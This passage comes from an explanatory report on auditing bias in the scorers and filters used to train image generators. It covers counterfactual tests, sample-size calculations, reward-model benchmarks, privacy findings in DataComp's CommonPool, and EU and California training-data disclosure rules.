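Cai and colleagues correct the generator with an opposite bias. Their scorer built to prefer women learned from 2.94 million pairs of a man and a woman doing the same thing, and it reduced the share of men in the videos from 90% to 65%. They chose not to build a neutral scorer because they expected it to reinforce the existing imbalance. By the formula for training with a drift penalty, a neutral scorer would leave the imbalance as it was, while a scorer that rates women higher by $\delta$ would change the odds to

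$$\frac{\text{men after}}{\text{women after}}=\frac{\text{men before}}{\text{women before}}\times e^{-\delta/\beta}$$

Going from 90% men to an even split requires $e^{-\delta/\beta}=1/9$. If the generator already produces equal numbers of men and women for another activity, the same adjustment would make 90% of the people in those videos women. One fixed bias can therefore correct the average while creating new imbalances in particular activities. Cai and colleagues also warn that anyone could use the method to exclude a group deliberately.

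*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) presents MultiMaxPO, a method that rewards a generator when a set of images for the same prompt covers a list of categories, such as perceived races, rather than always pushing it towards one group. On prompts not used in training, the method raised a fairness score by 0.22 to 0.36 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 for FLUX.1-dev, while maintaining image quality and the match to the prompt. Three automatic evaluators produced these scores, so the result still depends on classifiers that estimate race from appearance. A developer also has to choose the listed groups in advance, and the generator gets no reward for showing anyone outside them.

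## How such scorers can be audited

What an auditor can learn depends mainly on access to the scorer, the images it scored, its developers' records of how they built it, and enough computing power to retrain a model. For example, anyone can download PickScore and test it on matched portraits, but only Tencent can find out which web images the scorer behind WeLM-Image rejected.

### Tests that need only the scorer

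An auditor who can run a scorer can test it on counterfactual image sets. Comparing each picture with its partner cancels out most other variation, so small sets can be enough. For example, if the score differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.02 in cosine similarity, about 64 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.007.

Judging by DataComp's thresholds for ViT-L/14, lowering all of a group's scores by even 0.007 would reduce its pass rate by about 3 percentage points near the threshold that keeps the top 30%. A counterfactual test can show that a scorer reacts to who is in a picture, but not how many images a filter removes for that reason. That number depends on which pictures and captions are in the pool and how many score near the threshold.

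With access to the embeddings, the auditor can also look for what drives a score. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a long list of directions in the embedding space, called features, and rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few of them:

$$x=\mu+\sum_k f_k d_k+\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant vector, $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, $f_k$ is its strength in this image (zero for most features), and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the sum leaves out. The score from a linear head, such as LAION's aesthetic predictor, then splits into parts:

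$$s=w\cdot x+b=(w\cdot\mu+b)+\sum_k f_k\,(w\cdot d_k)+w\cdot\varepsilon$$

If one feature responds to plain backgrounds, with $f_k=0.5$ and $w\cdot d_k=-0.8$, it lowers the score of a museum's photograph of a bowl by 0.4. The auditor could use this calculation to check whether the style of museum photographs or the objects themselves lower the predictor's scores.

The features come without names, though, so an auditor has to guess what each one means from the images in which it is strongest. A feature that seems to mean "woman" may respond to make-up instead. A bias can also be spread over many weak features or remain in $\varepsilon$. The method doesn't measure how often a feature occurs in a pool. The sum also doesn't work for ImageReward, because its network mixes image and text before it produces a score.

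### Comparing pass rates

To calculate pass rates, which show what a filter removes, an auditor needs the raw pool as well as the scores. A dataset containing only the image-text pairs that passed, such as LAION-5B, is not enough, even with its published scores. Pass rates also don't show why a filter removes what it does. The DataComp audit, for example, could not separate the effects of language, caption quality and associations in CLIP.

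The number of labelled pairs needed from each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the average pass rate and $d$ is the gap to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call the power of the test. For a gap of 3 points around a pass rate of 0.27,

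$$n=\frac{2\times0.27\times0.73\times7.84}{0.03^2}\approx3{,}400$$

The DataComp audit's gender sample had 2,444 faces labelled female and 3,070 labelled male, which gave it about a 70% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. To get 3,400 faces labelled female by the same method, the audit would have needed about 140,000 random images instead of 100,000. Detecting a 1.5-point gap would take four times as many faces as detecting a 3-point gap.

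Wrong labels make the gap look smaller because they put some members of each group in the other. If the groups are equally large and a share $e$ of each gets the wrong label, a true gap of $d$ is measured as $(1-2e)\,d$, and the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$.

| Labels that are wrong | A 3-point gap looks like | Pairs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 points | 3,400 |
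| 5% | 2.7 points | 4,200 |
| 10% | 2.4 points | 5,400 |
| 20% | 1.8 points | 9,500 |

Labelling errors distort the measured gap more when a group is small. Suppose 5% of the people in a pool belong to a group, and the labelling program mislabels 5% of them and 5% of everyone else. Half the people it assigns to the group then don't belong there. The measured gap roughly halves, to about 1.5 points, and the auditor needs about 13,900 pairs per group to detect it.

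If people check a subsample of the labels, the auditor can estimate the error rate and correct the size of the gap, but can't recover the lost precision. If the labeling errors depend on the score, as they may when CLIP supplies both the scores and the labels, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

Even with perfect labels, two other factors raise the number of images needed per group above 3,400. Images from the same website resemble one another. If each site supplies five images and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the auditor needs about 4,800 per group. Even without that similarity, an auditor who tests 20 gaps and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% needs about 6,500 per group.

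### Retraining and tracing

Auditors can measure a filter's effect by training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. This can reveal effects that nobody thought to count in the pool, and it is how Google DeepMind found the loss on cultural tests. But the comparison doesn't show which of the missing pairs mattered, and it takes a lot of compute. One run at DataComp's largest scale took about 41,000 GPU-hours. Three runs on each of the two datasets, which would give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance, would take about 250,000. Smaller runs need less compute but can mislead, since the benefit of filtering changed with scale in DataComp.

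Tracing uses documents and datasets to find out who rated a scorer's training images and under what instructions. It showed that AI enthusiasts and contest photographers supplied the ratings for LAION's aesthetic predictor, and it uncovered abuse material in Pick-a-Pic. Its main weakness is that it can't by itself prove that particular raters caused a particular bias. An auditor could test that by retraining the scorer on other people's ratings and comparing the scores. This takes relatively little compute, especially if the scorer is only a linear head.

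Tracing works only as long as the records survive, and some of those for LAION's predictor are already missing.

### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers can use a benchmark to compare reward models without assembling new images. Most benchmarks test whether a scorer prefers the better of two images, not whether it treats people alike. *MJ-Bench* tests both. Its 2024 version has preference pairs for prompt match, safety and image quality, and a separate set of pictures for bias.

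The bias test uses pictures of people in 80 occupations and 60 fields of study, edited to vary their apparent age, race and gender. The occupation pictures also vary in nationality and religion. A scorer should rate all versions of a picture equally. The benchmark reports the share of image pairs whose scores differ by less than a set amount, and two measures of how widely the scores spread relative to their average.

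*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) uses newer and harder images. Its text-to-image part contains 1,000 pairs from generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image. Nine vision-language models first judged each pair in both orders, and the team removed pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then compared the images in the remaining pairs, and the team dropped those on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. On the final pairs, annotators agreed 95.3% of the time.

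The table gives percentages. The safety and quality columns leave out ties. Guessing would give 50% in those columns and the last one.

| Scorer | MJ-Bench, safety | MJ-Bench, quality | MJ-Bench, people scored alike | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 33.3 | 68.4 | 57.4 | 51.0 |
| ImageReward | 38.7 | 81.8 | 40.9 | 54.0 |
| HPS (v2.1 in MJ-Bench, v2 in the other) | 41.3 | 93.5 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
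| PickScore | 42.2 | 89.6 | 31.0 | 58.6 |
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | 53.6 | 92.5 | 61.4 | – |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 98.7 | 65.8 | 60.3 |

The results in the last column are based on 1,000 pairs and have a margin of error of about 3 points, so CLIP's result can't be distinguished from guessing. The newer HPSv3 reached 60.2%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which has since been superseded, scored highest, at 74.4%. These figures would probably be higher on ordinary pairs, because the team removed pairs that judges found easy.

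Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of image pairs when the two images came from different generators, but on only 70.4% when they came from the same one. The lower figure matters more for GRPO training, which always compares images from a single generator.

MJ-Bench seems to overstate how well scorers judge image quality. HPSv2.1 got 93.5% of its pairs right, but in Yunqi Hong's test of clean and distorted pictures, HPS did no better than guessing. MJ-Bench made its bad images by blurring good ones or repainting part of a person, and these faults may be easier to detect than the ones a generator develops during training. The safety results also need careful interpretation. GPT-4o never rated the unsafe image above the safe one, but it rated about 65% of the pairs as ties. The contrastive scorers may rate unsafe images higher because those images fit the prompt better.

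In these main results, plain CLIP scored people more evenly than the preference-trained PickScore and ImageReward on all three bias measures, so the results don't show that preference training makes scorers fairer. *MJ-Bench* concludes that vision-language judges give more accurate feedback on bias, but Claude 3 Opus (57.7%) and Gemini Ultra (55.6%) scored people alike about as often as CLIP did.

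The bias measures have flaws of their own. A scorer that hardly reacts to anything will score people alike, and the best result, 83.7%, belongs to a small LLaVA model that picked the image matching the prompt in only 22.0% of pairs when ties counted as errors. One of the two spread measures is

$$1-\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\mu$ is their mean. Scores of 2 and 4 give 0.67. Adding 10 to both raises the result to 0.92, although the scorer prefers the same picture by the same margin. Preference scorers have no natural zero, so this measure can't rank them fairly unless the scores are first put on a common scale.

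The 2025 version of *MJ-Bench* added composition and visualization to the categories and kept bias. GPT-4o still had the best average. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) included safety as one of its six domains, but it tested judges of written answers rather than generated images. Its successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, scores neither safety nor bias, and Hu and colleagues leave both to later extensions. A developer who picks the reward model with the highest score on the newer benchmark therefore can't tell from that score how the model treats different groups.

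### What a public pool makes possible

DataComp's raw pool, CommonPool, is public, so outsiders can examine it in ways its builders didn't. Rachel Hong, who led the audit of DataComp's similarity filter, later worked with lawyers to search the pool for personal information. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded the smallest version, a random 0.1% of the 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and found images of credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

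Their count of résumés shows how they got from a small sample to an estimate for the whole pool:

1. A keyword search of the text inside images returned 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 were still online.
2. After removing illegible, fake and irrelevant documents by hand, the team had 805 résumés and cover letters.
3. For 168 of these, it found a public profile or news article that matched on at least three details, such as a job title and a university.
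4. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 168,000 for the whole pool, with a confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000.

The real total is probably higher, since the search missed some résumés and not everyone has a public profile.

The team also checked DataComp's face blurring. A detector marks faces in the pool, and the download program blurs them by default. In a random sample of 100,000 images, Amazon Rekognition found faces in 1,445 where DataComp's detector had found none. The team checked all 1,445 by hand and found real human faces in only 854; the rest were drawings or false alarms. Scaled to the whole pool, this gives an estimate of 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces, most of them small. Without the check by hand, the estimate would have been about 185 million.

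Gadre and colleagues trained models on the pool with and without face blurring. Both kinds did about equally well on their benchmarks, and models trained on blurred images could still predict race and gender better than chance. The blurred images evidently still contained clues to both, whether in faces the blurring missed or elsewhere in the pictures.

However, images in a public pool become unavailable over time. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer worked, and in about a fifth of those cases the website refused access. The missing images had slightly higher similarity scores on average, so an audit of the remaining images would slightly underestimate the pass rate. The captions are still available, so an auditor can compare languages and words across the full sample, but can compare faces only in the remaining images.

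Even CommonPool went through its builders' safety filters before release, so nobody outside the team can calculate pass rates for that step. With a private pool, outsiders can't calculate pass rates for any step. They can count the people in a finished generator's images, but they can't tell whether a missing group was rare on the web, removed by a filter or lost during reward training.

### What disclosure law requires

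The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can include image generators, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Developers report how many images they have after filtering by choosing one of three ranges, the largest being "more than 1 billion". They also name the large public datasets they used and list the websites that supplied most of the data they scraped themselves.

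Under the template, a developer that used only part of a large public dataset has to describe its general approach to choosing that part. A developer that trained on the LAION images with high aesthetic scores would therefore have to mention the selection, but apparently not the predictor's name or the cutoff score. The template doesn't require even a general description of the selection for data that developers scrape themselves.

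The template has a section on removing illegal content, which covers keyword lists and classifiers in general terms. Under the template, such measures "do not include data selection practices" meant to make a model more capable, which excludes similarity filters and aesthetic predictors. The European Commission says it wanted to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". But one stated purpose of the summary is to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data are, and they can't tell from the summary which groups a filter removed.

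Reward training gets slightly more attention. Developers must describe ratings they commissioned from people and used in training. They must also give information about other AI models whose outputs they trained on, including outputs used as feedback in reinforcement learning. That wording could cover a reward model, but it doesn't mention biases in the model's scores.

The Act also requires technical documentation that is more detailed than the summary. Under Annex XI, as adopted in 2024, it must cover how the developer obtained, selected and filtered the data, and any methods for detecting biases in it. The annex doesn't specifically mention thresholds or rejected data. Developers give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national regulators on request, so the public doesn't see it. Developers of open-source models are exempt from providing it unless the Act classes their models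 as a systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and applies to generative systems released since 2022. The amended text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must say whether they did "any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets" and for what purpose. A sentence such as "we removed low-quality images to improve results" might be enough to comply.

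Neither California's law nor the EU's public summary requires a developer to name a similarity filter, state its threshold or show what it rejected.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the state's AI data disclosure law violates free speech and exposes trade secrets. *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (Brittain, 2026) reports that a judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on November 18, 2026, and had not published a ruling ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries, as Hattingh notes in a commentary on the case.

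### What a useful disclosure would contain

The audits suggest what outsiders would need:

- the name and version of each scorer, its threshold, and its place in the sequence of filters
- the number of images before and after each filter
- pass rates by language, type of website and apparent group of the people shown, with sample sizes and estimated labelling errors
- a random sample of the raw pool with its scores, including rejected pairs, for auditors to examine
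- for a reward model, who the raters were, what instructions they followed, and its scores on counterfactual images

A sample of about 140,000 pairs, or about 0.001% of a pool the size of CommonPool, would be enough to look for a 3-point gender gap if the labels were as good as those in the DataComp audit. Rare groups would need a larger or targeted sample.

Developers compute the scores anyway, so saving a random sample before filtering adds little work. Labelling the people in images is harder because it requires human checks, and guessing someone's race from a photograph creates sensitive data about that person, which European privacy law restricts. A developer could start with language and websites, which avoid most of that problem. The EU already lets small companies list fewer websites, and a similar rule could limit how much auditing they have to do.

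**Trade secrets.** xAI calls its training data "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This argument partly applies to filters too. Entrants in DataComp all start from the same pool, so differences between their results come from how they select the data. But a competitor would learn little about how to build a filter from pass rates by group. A regulator or an independent auditor could receive the scorer and its threshold in confidence, while the public saw the pass rates.

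Someone who knows which classifier a service uses can alter an image until it passes. This is a good reason to keep the details of an output checker confidential, since users can try repeatedly. The case for keeping a similarity filter secret is weaker, although a website owner who knew the threshold could write captions to get advertisements into a dataset. The images a safety filter rejects need the strictest protection, because a public list of their links could lead people to abuse material. Auditors should study them only under controlled access, and only specialists with legal authority should handle suspected child abuse images.
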